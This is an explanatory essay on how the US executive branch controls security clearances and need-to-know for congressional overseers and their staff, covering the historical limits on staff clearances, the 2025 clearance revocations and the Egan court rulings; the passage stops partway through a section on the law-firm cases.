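# When the overseen agency controls who is cleared to oversee it

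## What does it mean to be cleared, and who decides?

The United States government keeps much of its military, intelligence and diplomatic work secret, and it assigns legislators, judges and inspectors to check that work. These overseers can judge only what they are able to see, and the agency they oversee often decides who gets to see it.

What an official may read depends on more than being "cleared". One official has to classify the information, another has to find the reader trustworthy (this finding is the security clearance), and someone has to judge that the reader requires that particular information for their work, which is the need to know. For the most closely held programmes, someone also has to put the reader on an access list and brief them, a step that officials call reading in. A person who has passed every step except this one can still learn nothing about the programme.

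### Classification and clearance

Most of these rules come from the President. The main one, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), sets three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The President, the Vice President, and agency heads and other officials whom the President designates can classify information, as can subordinates with a written delegation. Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act. For other information, the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (last updated May 2026) explains that the agency that originates the information determines its level. Congress takes no part in individual classification decisions.

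The order restrains the classifier. An official must be able to identify or describe the damage, must leave the information unclassified where there is significant doubt, and may never classify in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. That last rule looks like the important one for an overseer, but it is hard to enforce. The order encourages "authorized holders" to challenge classifications they think improper, but these are by definition people who already have access. Appeals go to a panel of senior officials from across the executive branch. An agency head who loses there can appeal to the President, and the information stays secret in the meantime. Outsiders can ask for a declassification review, but an agency may refuse to say whether a record exists if its existence is classified.

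Clearance, by contrast, is a finding about a person. Under the order, someone may have access to classified information once an agency head or the head's designee has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. In 1994, Congress passed a law, codified in the U.S. Code (2014), that required the President to establish binding procedures for access within 180 days. Another provision of the U.S. Code makes the Director of National Intelligence, or another officer the President chooses, responsible for directing the oversight of clearance investigations and decisions at every federal agency. The executive branch therefore runs the clearance system that Congress required, including for people who work for Congress.

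*A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that more than four million people held a security clearance in October 2017. Of these, 2.8 million had access to classified information, and 1.19 million of those held a Top Secret clearance. No agency would show the workings of a secret surveillance programme to 1.19 million people, so a clearance alone gives access to little.

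### Need to know, compartments and reading in

President Clinton's executive order *Access to Classified Information* (1995) most clearly shows the difference between access to a level of classified material and access to a specific item. An employee has a "need for access" if the job requires material at a given level, such as Secret, and a "need to know" if a particular task requires a particular document. An official can therefore have a need for access throughout a career and still have no need to know what a given document says.

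Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis that agencies hold in compartments requiring approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. According to POGO, the candidate goes through an additional background investigation, and then either a Defense Department office or the intelligence community decides whether the candidate is eligible. An eligible person must still show a need to know to see a particular item or category of SCI.

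Special access programmes have stricter safeguards and access rules than their classification level would normally require. Unless the President authorises otherwise, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, and their principal deputies may create one. Under the Obama administration's order, they may do so only where a statute requires it, or where the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary criteria would not protect it. They must also keep each programme's access list reasonably small. Every year the agency head or principal deputy reviews whether each programme still meets the requirements, so the agency that runs a programme is also the first to check it.

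The Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, provides a limited outside check. It is responsible for ensuring that agencies follow the order, which gives its director access to special access programmes. But the head of the agency under review can decide to restrict that access to the director and one other employee or, for programmes that are "extraordinarily sensitive and vulnerable", to the director alone. In the office's reviews of an agency's wider handling of secrets, the President decides whether to refuse access. An agency that sees an exceptional national security risk in opening some category of information has 60 days to recommend refusal, and the office cannot see that information until the President responds.

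To be read in to a compartmented programme, a person must be approved for access, receive a briefing and formally acknowledge it, usually by signing a nondisclosure agreement that covers the programme's information. This description comes from the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of the Justice and Defense departments, the CIA, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Who gives the approval varies with the programme. For Senate committee aides, POGO reports that the committee's chair and its senior minority member determine access to SCI and special access programmes "in coordination with the Intelligence Community".

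### Members of Congress and their aides

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance. The U.S. Code exempts them from the executive branch's procedures for access to classified information, along with the President, the Vice President, Supreme Court justices and the federal judges whom the President appoints. According to POGO, the constitutional reason is that members' offices entitle them to classified information. If an agency could find senators ineligible, it could choose which ones oversee it.

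The exemption covers only the determination that a person is eligible for access, though. Under a Justice Department regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, members of Congress and judges need no such determination. But before classified information leaves the department, the head of the office releasing it must decide that the release is proper, and the agency that originated the information can forbid it. The executive branch can therefore still refuse information to a legislator who has no clearance problem.

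The House requires every member to swear not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow. The Senate imposes no such oath on senators, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The same Justice Department regulation does not exempt aides. Congressional staff who require access need a finding of eligibility from the department's security officer, as do law clerks and court reporters. An expedited background investigation takes about 90 days, according to the regulation, and people who will need access for congressional proceedings are asked to start well ahead. A member therefore cannot simply bring in a new expert when a hearing turns technical. Both chambers generally require a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement before an aide sees classified material, though no single rule requires every legislative employee to hold a clearance. The chambers,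 not the executive, limit how many aides each member may have cleared.

This matters because members rely on staff to read large volumes of material and brief them on it. According to POGO's primer, as of early 2020 a majority of members had no aide with both a Top Secret clearance and SCI eligibility. POGO also argues that the government has come to classify information at more restrictive levels over the decades, partly because officials have incentives to over-classify, while the clearances generally available to congressional aides have not kept pace. A member without such an aide may be entitled to hear about a compartmented programme but have nobody on their own staff to ask whether the briefing made sense. It is hard to dispute that Congress loses some oversight this way, though the primer does not measure how much.

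### Who determines need to know?

The division of labour on clearance is fairly settled, but Congress and the executive disagree about who decides whether someone has a need to know. According to POGO, congressional rules leave that decision to the relevant congressional office, while the executive leaves it to the agency where the information originated.

The executive branch now defines need to know as its own decision. Clinton's 1995 order defined it as a determination by "an authorized holder" of the information and named no branch of government, so a congressional committee that already had a document might have claimed to be such a holder. The Obama administration's order ruled out that reading by defining need to know as "a determination within the executive branch". Congress never agreed to this definition, but the order binds the agencies that hold the documents.

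The congressional sources support a weaker claim than POGO's summary suggests. The Congressional Research Service says that congressional offices "may on their own require" a need to know from individual aides who want certain classified information. The House Armed Services Committee's rules let members, and aides with the right clearance, see its classified material if they have a need to know and ask to see it. Congress applies both restrictions internally, mostly to material it already holds, and neither obliges an agency to hand anything over.

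The two claims conflict less often than one might expect because they mostly apply at different times. While the agency still holds the information, its judgement prevails. Once a committee has it, the committee's rules determine who else in Congress may read it. Even then, the executive keeps some influence, because the House Intelligence Committee's rules allow limits on access for people outside the committee at the executive's request. The committee adopted that rule itself and could presumably drop it.

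According to the Congressional Research Service in *The Protection of Classified Information*, the Supreme Court has never directly addressed how far Congress may constrain the executive's power over classified information. The Court has said several times that the President's authority to control access comes primarily from the Constitution and exists "quite apart from any explicit congressional grant", but these remarks are dicta, meaning that they were not part of what the Court decided and do not bind later courts. Some readers take them to mean that the President's control is complete. The 1994 law is slight evidence against that reading, because in it Congress assumed that it could tell the President to set access procedures.

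The executive defines need to know by whether the recipient requires the information to perform a lawful governmental function. When that function is oversight, the originating agency ends up judging what its overseer requires in order to check it. Even an agency acting in good faith could misjudge this, because it cannot know what questions the overseer would ask after reading the file, and one with something to hide has a motive to understate what the overseer needs. There is a reasonable case for leaving the judgement with the agency, since it knows which detail would expose a source and has to deal with the consequences of a leak. But these reasons concern the harm disclosure could do, not whether the overseer needs the information.

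### The President's Surveillance Program

Much of the public evidence on how these decisions work in practice comes from one case, the President's Surveillance Program. President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to begin these secret activities in October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, and renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, with some changes. The programme ended in early 2007. In one part of it, according to the Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, the NSA intercepted, without a court order, international communications with one end in the United States where there were reasonable grounds to believe that a participant belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The administration acknowledged this part in December 2005, after a series of articles in the *New York Times*, and called it the Terrorist Surveillance Program. The rest was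 still classified when the inspectors general reported in 2009. In December 2013 the government declassified the other main element, which ODNI's *DNI Announces the Release of Additional Documents Related to Collection Activities* describes as the bulk collection of telephone and internet metadata (records about communications without their content). While the programme ran, the access list was short and the White House controlled it. Alberto Gonzales, who was White House Counsel when it began and later became Attorney General, told the Justice Department's inspector general that President Bush personally decided every request to read in anyone without an operational role, including Justice Department officials.

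## Which congressional staff may be cleared, and who sets the limits?

Members of Congress need no security clearance, but their aides do, and an aide's application passes back and forth between Congress and the executive branch. The rules distinguish committee staff, who work under a committee's chair, from personal staff, who work for one senator or representative. Both chambers allow each member only a few cleared personal aides. For decades, no personal aide in either chamber could get approval for SCI, the intelligence material that agencies keep in compartments, and those in the House still cannot.

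### One application from start to finish

Members of Congress take the first step in getting their staff cleared, without the involvement of executive officials. According to the Congressional Research Service, House members determine which positions in their offices require a security clearance. The employing member must then send a request on official letterhead to the House Sergeant at Arms, whose office runs the chamber's security. For committee staff, the committee's chair chooses the position and sends the letter. Senators and Senate committee chairs write to the Director of Senate Security.

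The chamber's security office then handles the paperwork, so Congress still controls the application. A House applicant has 30 days to complete the forms and must meet the Sergeant at Arms, according to POGO. In the Senate, the Office of Senate Security gives the applicant the forms, collects them and files them with the appropriate agency. The office also applies the chamber's limits, so it can stop an application. POGO complained in its testimony to Senate appropriators, *Senate Should Expand Capacity to Conduct Oversight Over Classified Programs*, that the office's director was relying on a 30-year-old manual to decline to process clearances. In POGO's view, the manual gave the office no authority over what senators could see.

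An executive agency then investigates the aide, decides whether to grant the clearance and pays for the work. If it refuses, the House Sergeant at Arms can help the aide appeal but cannot appeal on the aide's behalf. Congressional staff cannot get the interim clearances available in the executive branch, so they have to wait for the final decision.

At least one committee chair rejected the executive's role in clearing staff. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, thought it violated the separation of powers. He set up a parallel process through the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, to approve or deny clearances for his committee's staff. The agencies still held the documents these aides might need to see. Smithberger (2020) of POGO describes Brooks's process in a footnote to *Testimony of Mandy Smithberger*, given to House appropriators.

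Once the agency grants a clearance, the application returns to Congress. The chamber's security office must then brief the aide before the aide can see classified material. Cleared staff also attend a refresher every year and briefings on foreign travel and counterintelligence.

The adviser can now read Top Secret material if she has a need to know, but she needs separate approval from the executive to read SCI. In May 1986, the Director of Central Intelligence, William Casey, signed CIA's *Revised Guidelines and Procedures for the Issuance of Compartmented Approvals*, which set out how that approval worked for several intelligence compartments. The procedure is forty years old and Casey's post no longer exists, but the document is unusually specific about what the executive wanted to know.

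Under Casey's procedure, a committee or subcommittee chair wrote to the agency concerned, named the aide and gave a reason. Five kinds of work qualified: legislation authorising intelligence agencies, legislation funding them, legally authorised reviews of them, oversight by the two intelligence committees, and other legislative matters that "of necessity" required compartmented intelligence. The agency sent the request and its own decision to the CIA's director of congressional affairs, who had to "validate" the need to know. Another CIA official reviewed the security finding, and Casey settled any dispute.

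Even when there was a good reason for direct access, the guidelines allowed it only if someone had shown that a sanitised version, with sources and methods removed, would not meet the committee's requirement. The burden of proof fell on the overseer, who usually cannot tell what a sanitised version leaves out. Each approval also ended once the requirement it was granted for had been met.

A letter from the CIA (1978) shows an earlier version of the procedure. On 13 September 1978 the Defense Department asked to process compartmented clearances for David Harbold, who worked on the investigations staff of the House Appropriations Committee. The CIA agreed twelve days later, because "a valid need for access has been demonstrated". The Defense Department began its security processing only after that, so the executive branch decided whether Harbold needed the material before it checked whether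 he could be trusted with it.

### The limits today

The House and Senate set the limits in their own security manuals. The following limits come from the Congressional Research Service's May 2026 report, except for the SCI change in the Senate, which is based on press reports from 2021.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared aides in a personal office | Two | Two, plus one fellow or detailee cleared by an executive agency and one system administrator |
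| Extra aide for committee work | None | One for members of Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, or the Appropriations subcommittees on Defense and on State and Foreign Operations |
| Waiver of the limit | None listed | The majority or minority leader may grant one |
| SCI for personal office staff | Not allowed | Not allowed until November 2021; one aide per senator since then |
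| Aides shared between a member and a committee | Count as personal staff | Count as personal staff |
| Committee staff | The chair decides which positions require a clearance | The chair decides which positions require a clearance |

The rule on shared aides prevents a representative from getting around the other rules by putting her adviser on a committee's payroll for, say, two days a week. To become eligible for SCI, the adviser would have to leave the representative's office and work for the committee.

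The House Armed Services Committee has slightly loosened the limits for its own members. Under a rule the committee made, each member may designate one personal aide, and an alternate, with a Top Secret clearance to read the committee's classified material. The rule does not extend to SCI.

Congress itself limits which staff may be cleared. Both chambers' manuals say that staff clearances should be kept to "the absolute minimum required" for official business. According to POGO, both chambers also refuse new clearances for a retiring member's personal staff during the member's last year in office. A representative who has announced her retirement can still vote on secret programmes that year, but if one of her two cleared aides leaves, she cannot get a replacement cleared.

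### How the ban on SCI for personal aides began

The SCI ban has a different origin from the numerical limits. On 22 November 1977, the CIA circulated a one-page memorandum to the intelligence agencies' security officials, stating the executive's policy that committee staff would receive SCI approvals "as required" and members' personal staff would not receive them (CIA, 1977).

Six days later Stansfield Turner, then Director of Central Intelligence, explained the policy to the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *Letter to the Honorable Daniel K. Inouye from Stansfield Turner*, Turner (1977) wrote that members had asked him several times that year to clear their personal aides, and he had refused each time. He argued that with 535 members of Congress, the number of people who might gain access would be "formidable". Committees also had rules and storage for compartmented material,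 which personal offices lacked, and could discipline staff who broke the rules. Finally, he argued that a committee's chairman was "in the best position to determine a staff member's actual need to know".

The executive now claims this judgement for itself. Turner left it with the chairmen only briefly. In 1978 he wrote to the Speaker of the House, Thomas "Tip" O'Neill, and to the President of the Senate that his legislative counsel would review all clearance requests for congressional staff. The letters survive as enclosures to Hitz (1978), *Letter to Honorable Melvin Price from Frederick P. Hitz*, in which Hitz told the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee that his own office at the CIA would review the committee staff's existing compartmented clearances as well as any new ones.

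POGO describes the outcome as an agreement between Turner and O'Neill to alter the number of cleared personal aides, as part of a government-wide effort to reduce clearances. On the SCI ban, though, Turner's letter reads more like an announcement. He told O'Neill that personal staff "have been denied such access and I have reaffirmed this policy", and asked for his support in getting committee chairmen to accept the new procedures. The executive had therefore imposed the ban before any agreement with O'Neill. Turner justified it by citing the statutory duty Congress had given him to protect intelligence sources and methods.

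Turner made one exception, for selected aides to the leaders of both chambers, after the Senate's majority and minority leaders jointly asked for it. As a result, the leaders, who had the most power to contest the ban, no longer needed to. Smithberger made a similar point four decades later in Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*, saying that party leaders have little to gain from wider access because their own aides already have what they need.

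Casey repeated the ban in 1986. The restriction began as an executive refusal but is now also a congressional rule. The Congressional Research Service cites the House's own security manual for the House's present ban. The House forwards no such applications from personal offices, so the executive would not have to refuse any. The Senate's basic numerical limits date from January 1990, according to POGO, and still appear in the version of the Senate manual that took effect in November 2020.

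The promised reduction in clearances did not last in the executive branch, where POGO reports that the number of cleared staff has grown since the 1970s. According to the Turner–O'Neill correspondence, 431 congressional staff had compartmented clearances in 1978 and another 591 had Secret or Top Secret clearances, including staff at support agencies such as the General Accounting Office.

### The Senate Intelligence Committee's designees

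The Senate found a way to give some members their own SCI-cleared aide without directly challenging the ban. An earlier version, in place by 1977, let senators designate a personal aide to help with a particular committee's work and receive funds for the aide's salary. Turner treated these aides as personal staff and, with the agreement of the committees concerned, refused them compartmented access.

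In October 2004 the Senate voted 79 to 6 for a resolution that changed how its intelligence committee hires staff. The text, which POGO reprints, requires the committee to hire one employee for each member, chosen by that member. These employees work in the committee's offices and must meet its clearance requirements. They have the same access to committee records as other committee staff, unless the chairman and vice chairman decide otherwise.

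This design answers Turner's 1977 objections. Designees are committee employees subject to committee discipline, the documents stay in committee storage, and there cannot be more designees than committee members. Yet the senator chooses the designee and, according to POGO, can also dismiss them. A senator who disagrees with the chairman therefore has an adviser who can read much of the same material and whose job does not depend on the chairman. Designees still cannot attend briefings that the executive gives only to members.

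POGO says designees have made the Senate's oversight more robust. That is plausible, but the group offers no before-and-after comparison. The House Intelligence Committee has no designees, though its members have asked for them. The House could create these posts itself, but the executive branch would still have to approve each designee's access to SCI.

### Senator Murphy's proposals and the 2021 change

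Designees did not help senators on other committees. POGO reports that 637 Senate staff had active clearances as of April 2019. Of these, 284 had Top Secret clearances with SCI eligibility, and the other 353 had Secret or Top Secret clearances without it. But only 37 of the 100 senators had an aide who could see SCI.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, tried to change this in September 2019 with an amendment to the bill that funds Congress. It would have required the Office of Senate Security to set up a procedure within 30 days for submitting one Top Secret-cleared aide per personal office for SCI eligibility. Bloomberg Government describes the measure as covering every senator, but the text that POGO prints covers only members of the five committees and subcommittees that already came with an extra cleared aide. Murphy also conceded the point that Congress and the executive dispute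 most, by specifying in the draft that the change would not alter the "established precedence" of the executive's decision on need to know.

Murphy said he withdrew the amendment because Mitch McConnell, the majority leader, was going to oppose it. McConnell gave him no reason, and McConnell's staff did not answer Bloomberg Government's questions. A Senate aide told the outlet that the Senate could change the policy at any time by having the director of the Office of Senate Security, whom the majority and minority leaders select, update its security manual. The aide said the executive branch could still refuse to clear the extra staff, but that it usually follows directions from appropriators because they control its money. On this account, the main obstacle in 2019 was inside the Senate.

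In November 2021 the new Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, told Democratic senators at a lunch that one aide for each senator could have a Top Secret/SCI clearance, on top of the existing allocations, according to The Hill's *Senators’ personal office staffers to get top security clearance*, which relied on a Politico report. The newsletter First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* more cautiously reported that each senator could designate one aide as eligible to apply, which left the decision with the executive.

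This rule probably still holds, but no Senate manual recent enough to settle the question appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 report does not mention the rule, but this is only weak evidence of a reversal, because the report takes its account of Senate limits from the November 2020 manual, published a year before Schumer's announcement. There is slight evidence that the rule survives in *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026), a list of requests to appropriators from an organisation called AGI. The list includes "Allowing One TS/SCI Cleared Staffer Per Member" among its proposals for the House only, which fits with the Senate already having it.

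### No change in the House

The House has not done the same. H.Res. 46, introduced in January 2025, would exclude from the limit of two those aides who are members of the armed forces, already hold Defense Department clearances, and work for representatives on certain national security committees. This would help a few offices that host military fellows, but it would not change the SCI ban. Congress Docket's *Amending the Rules of the House of Representatives* (2025) shows no action on the resolution after the day it was introduced, and the Congressional Research Service still called it a proposal in May 2026.

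Another resolution would tighten the rules. According to Congress.wiki (2026), H.Res. 1237, which Representative Pat Fallon introduced in April 2026, would require every House member, and all House staff with classified access, to complete counterintelligence training each Congress or lose that access. It too had gone no further than its introduction. Unusually, it would cover members themselves, and the House itself would withhold their access.

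The House publishes no count of its cleared staff, so nobody outside Congress can say how many House aides would gain from a change. Smithberger guessed in 2020 that several hundred held Top Secret clearances. The executive branch must by law report its clearance numbers to Congress every year, but no law requires Congress to report its own. Representatives Susan Davis and Derek Kilmer proposed such a requirement as an amendment to the 2020 intelligence bill, but the House ruled it out of order. AGI was still asking for better tracking of House clearances in March 2026. The Senate figures from April 2019 appear to be the latest public ones, and they predate the rule that would have changed them most.

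### A vote on a secret programme

A representative on the agriculture committee may have to vote on a bill that funds a compartmented surveillance programme. The House Intelligence Committee holds the details. She can ask to see them, and the Intelligence Committee's chair decides after consulting its senior minority member. She may get full access, part of the file, a briefing instead, or nothing. The Intelligence Committee also decides whether she may take notes and whether a cleared aide may come with her.

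Permission to bring an aide does not help her much, because House rules prevent both of her aides with Top Secret clearances from holding SCI approval. Neither can read the file or discuss its contents with her afterwards. The committee's staff know the programme well and could answer her questions, but they work for a committee that may have written the bill and want her vote. She has no independent adviser to help her judge whether a cheaper or less intrusive programme would do the same job.

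If the House dropped its ban, she could put one aide forward, and the executive would decide whether the aide was eligible for SCI. The agency running the programme could still say the aide had no need to know about it. Under Casey's 1986 criteria it would have had a fair argument, since a floor vote is not obviously "direct involvement" in intelligence legislation. Since 2021 a senator in her position has been able to have one SCI-eligible aide, if the rule still stands, but that aide faces the same final decision by the executive.

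So the House created most of the obstacles in this example, and it could remove them by amending its manual and committee rules. Those amendments could not force the agency to read in the aide.

### The case for tight limits, and the reply

The argument for clearing few aides begins with leaks and espionage. Anyone who knows a secret might disclose it, carelessly or on purpose, and every cleared aide is another target for foreign intelligence services. Turner worried about the number of people and about offices without proper storage. He added in 1978 that most congressional requests for intelligence could be met without revealing sources and methods. If that is right, wider access would add risk and give Congress little that it needs. Some critics also argue that Congress should reduce over-classification so that fewer documents require special clearance.

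Smithberger's reply on numbers is strong. She estimated in 2020 that more than 100,000 executive branch employees and contractors had Top Secret/SCI clearances. One aide for each of Turner's 535 members would add about half of one per cent to that total. The comparison is imperfect because an aide who advises on every national security vote might ask about many programmes, while an agency employee works on only a few. Still, it is hard to argue that a few hundred more people would overwhelm a system that already clears so many.

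Senators whose committee or home state gives them a stake in the Energy Department's work can already have personal aides cleared for information on nuclear weapons design and manufacture, according to POGO's testimony. If these aides can handle that information, it is difficult to see why every form of SCI should be off limits to personal staff. Aides could read documents in secure rooms that the committees and security offices already run, which would address the more practical objection about storage.

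There is little evidence on how likely congressional staff are to leak. Turner's letters cite no leak by a congressional aide, and Smithberger bases her view that staff handle sensitive information with care on her organisation's experience. She proposes more counterintelligence training and the same punishments that executive-branch employees face, including prosecution, which would reduce the risk.

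Cost seems a weak objection. The Congressional Budget Office found that a similar Senate amendment would have "no budgetary impact", and many of the affected aides probably already have Top Secret clearances. The agencies that grant clearances pay to investigate staff, while Congress would need some money for record-keeping and storage.

Smithberger also assures critics that wider clearance would not give aides unlimited access, because whoever holds the information would still judge their need to know. This answers the worry about leaks but gives up much of the reform's purpose, since an agency that did not want a programme examined could accept every new clearance and still deny the aides access to that programme. The reform would help most with programmes that an agency is willing to explain, where members currently have no one qualified to understand the explanation. That would still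 be a real gain for a representative who now has to read the file by herself.

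## Can the executive withdraw a congressional aide's clearance?

The executive branch can withdraw an adviser's clearance, even if a senator waited months for it. In August 2025 it revoked the clearances of at least two people who worked for Democrats in Congress. Several judges have ruled against President Trump for withdrawing clearances from lawyers he disliked. But none of those rulings concerned anyone who worked for Congress, and courts still disagree about whether they may review such decisions.

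### The revocations of August 2025

On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she had revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials and released a memorandum naming them. Miller, Nakashima and Strobel, in *Continuing purge, Gabbard revokes security clearances of 37 current, former officials*, reported that the list included at least two people working for Democratic lawmakers, one of them Maher Bitar, national security adviser to Senator Adam Schiff of California. Bitar had also worked for Schiff when Schiff chaired the House Intelligence Committee. Under President Biden he was intelligence chief at the White House National Security Council, according to The Washington Times (2025), so he had already handled very sensitive material.

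Gabbard listed four kinds of misconduct in the memorandum: politicising or weaponising intelligence, failing to safeguard classified information, failing to meet professional standards of analysis, and other conduct that undermined the trust access requires. She alleged that the 37 had done some or all of these things but did not say who had done what. In a post on X she also accused them of leaking. Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* found no detailed evidence in either the memorandum or the post. North Shore News' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 current and former government officials* quotes her defence that a clearance is "a privilege, not a right".

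More than two dozen of the 37 had signed a 2019 letter saying the allegations about Trump's dealings with Ukraine were serious enough for impeachment proceedings. Three weeks before the announcement, the far-right activist Laura Loomer had posted a link to the letter and urged the administration to revoke the signatories' clearances. The Hill's *Gabbard strips security clearances of 37 intelligence officials* reports that she had also complained specifically about Bitar's clearance. This suggests a political motive for the overall list, though it does not show why Gabbard included Bitar.

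The 37 cases show little sign of individual review. Mark Feierstein, a former Obama and Biden official, told Miller and colleagues that he had not held a clearance since 2021. Charles Kupchan, who had advised President Obama on Europe, said that nobody had notified him or given him a chance to respond. Harry Hannah, who had spent 41 years in the intelligence community, learned of his revocation from a friend's email. A year later, Hannah (2026) wrote in *Purged by Tweet* that he still did not know what he had supposedly done wrong.

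The executive withdrew Bitar's clearance, and Congress could not reverse the decision even though he was a congressional aide. Schiff could keep employing Bitar but could not restore his access, and the executive would also decide whether to clear any replacement.

Some of the people on the list were potential witnesses in a criminal investigation of the former CIA director John Brennan. An intelligence official told Axios (*Own goal*, 2025) that they could still testify after losing their clearances, because a clearance only gives someone "the ability to see new material". An aide who oversees current programmes needs new material to do the job, though a witness may not.

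### The questions from the committee's minority

Gabbard's critics objected to the lack of process and the apparent motive. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the revocations "a reckless abuse of the security clearance process". An unnamed American official told Miller and colleagues that revoking a Senate aide's clearances "gets very close to, if not over, the line" of obstructing oversight.

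On 8 September, twelve House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to Gabbard that at least two of the 37 people who lost their clearances were "currently employed as congressional staff", which raised "serious separation of powers concerns". They argued that the revocations, some of which affected senior intelligence officers, were alarming whether or not she had evidence to justify them, because either the process for granting clearances was badly flawed or the government had needlessly lost a great deal of expertise.

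The Democrats asked seven questions and wanted written answers by 19 September. They asked what evidence supported each revocation, how investigators had gathered it, and which official had directed the process. They also asked whether Gabbard had followed established procedures, and whether the people concerned had received notice, supporting information and a chance to appeal. They asked whether she had consulted the heads and security officials of the agencies where some of the 37 worked. Finally, they asked why she had published the names, whether she had considered that some people might have worked under cover, and about the effect on intelligence work.

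None of the seven questions singled out the congressional aides. The Democrats asked whether Gabbard had consulted the agencies that employed people on the list, but not whether she had consulted the members of Congress who employed the aides. The omission is odd, given what they had just said about the separation of powers.

It is unclear whether Gabbard answered or whether Bitar recovered his clearance. No Republican on the committee signed the letter, and a letter from the minority alone does not compel a reply. By July 2026, Bill Pulte was the office's acting director. Deese (2026), in *ODNI urged to revoke security clearances for ex-Jack Smith team*, reported that a watchdog group was pressing Pulte to revoke the clearances of people who had worked for Smith, a former special counsel.

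### Department of the Navy v. Egan

Anyone who challenges a revocation in court must contend with *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. The Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a civilian labourer at a submarine facility, and removed him from his job because it required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an executive body that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal and some other penalties.

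The Board had authority to review the removal, but the Court held that it could not decide for itself whether Egan should have had the clearance. According to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*, the Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, which requires national security expertise. The Court also found no clear indication in the Civil Service Reform Act that Congress wanted the Board to redo these predictions.

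The Court also commented more broadly, in dicta, on the President's constitutional authority over classified information. Government lawyers and many judges have read *Egan* broadly, relying on these remarks and on the Court's reasoning about expertise. On this reading, a court may not examine why the executive withdrew a clearance, even if the stated reason was a pretext.

Courts may be unable to review a clearance decision even when an employee claims it was political punishment. Kelli-Ann Reilly had worked for the FBI as a financial analyst for 26 years when she told her supervisor that the 2020 election "involved irregularities" and that courts might overturn it. The FBI suspended her clearance within a month and later revoked it. She sued in Florida, claiming that the bureau had punished her for her political views. Judge Kyle Dudek called her allegations "profoundly troubling" but ruled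 that he had no jurisdiction to hear them (decision of 18 June 2026, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used*, 2026). An earlier appeals court decision, *Hill v. White*, required him to extend *Egan* even to suspensions and investigations.

J. William Leonard, a former director of the Information Security Oversight Office, sets out the narrow reading in The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*. The Court had to decide whether one executive body could review another's decision, and it concluded that Congress had not intended to allow this. The ruling therefore depended on a statute, and Congress could write a different one. Leonard cites the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, who pointed out that the Court limited its own deference with the words "unless Congress specifically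 has provided otherwise".

Leonard was an expert witness for the law firms that sued Trump over their clearances, so he was not neutral. Still, Congress has legislated on secrecy both before and after *Egan*. It passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, and in 1992 it created a review board to rule on agencies' requests to withhold records about President Kennedy's assassination.

Fisher and Leonard seem right about what the Court decided, but their reading mostly helps Congress, which could pass a law allowing review. It does much less for someone who sues before such a law exists. Even Abhishek Kambli, the Trump administration's lawyer, accepted that Congress had some role. He told an appeals court in May 2026 that the only remedies for an abusive revocation were impeachment, elections and a change in the law, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive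 orders*. Warner and the Republican senator Susan Collins had proposed such a change in June 2025, two months before Gabbard's list, in a bill that would bar the executive from revoking clearances over political views or for political retaliation. Leonard was still calling on Congress to legislate in the spring of 2026, so the bill had presumably not become law by then.

Lower courts do not all treat *Egan* as Judge Dudek did. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the judges called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit" on review. The difference could matter in another case, because a court without jurisdiction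 has to dismiss even a strong claim, while a court with jurisdiction can at least consider whether it could decide some part of the claim without second-guessing the security judgement.

*Egan* may protect an agency from judicial review even if it never formally revokes or refuses a clearance. In *Mowery v. National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency* (2022), the CIA had stopped processing a man for a post after a psychological evaluation, and said this was not a formal denial of clearance. The Fourth Circuit, another appeals court, treated the evaluation as the same kind of security judgement and would not review it. If courts applied that reasoning to Congress, an agency could let an aide's application stall and be as safe from review as if it had refused the clearance.

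### The law firms and Mark Zaid

From March 2025, Trump issued executive orders against law firms that had hired people or taken cases he objected to. The orders against Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey suspended their employees' clearances and restricted the firms' access to federal buildings. All four firms sued, and four district judges in Washington struck the orders down. The Texas Lawbook reports that Judge Loren AliKhan found the order against Susman Godfrey to be illegal retaliation that violated the First Amendment, and that the other three judges ruled essentially the same way.

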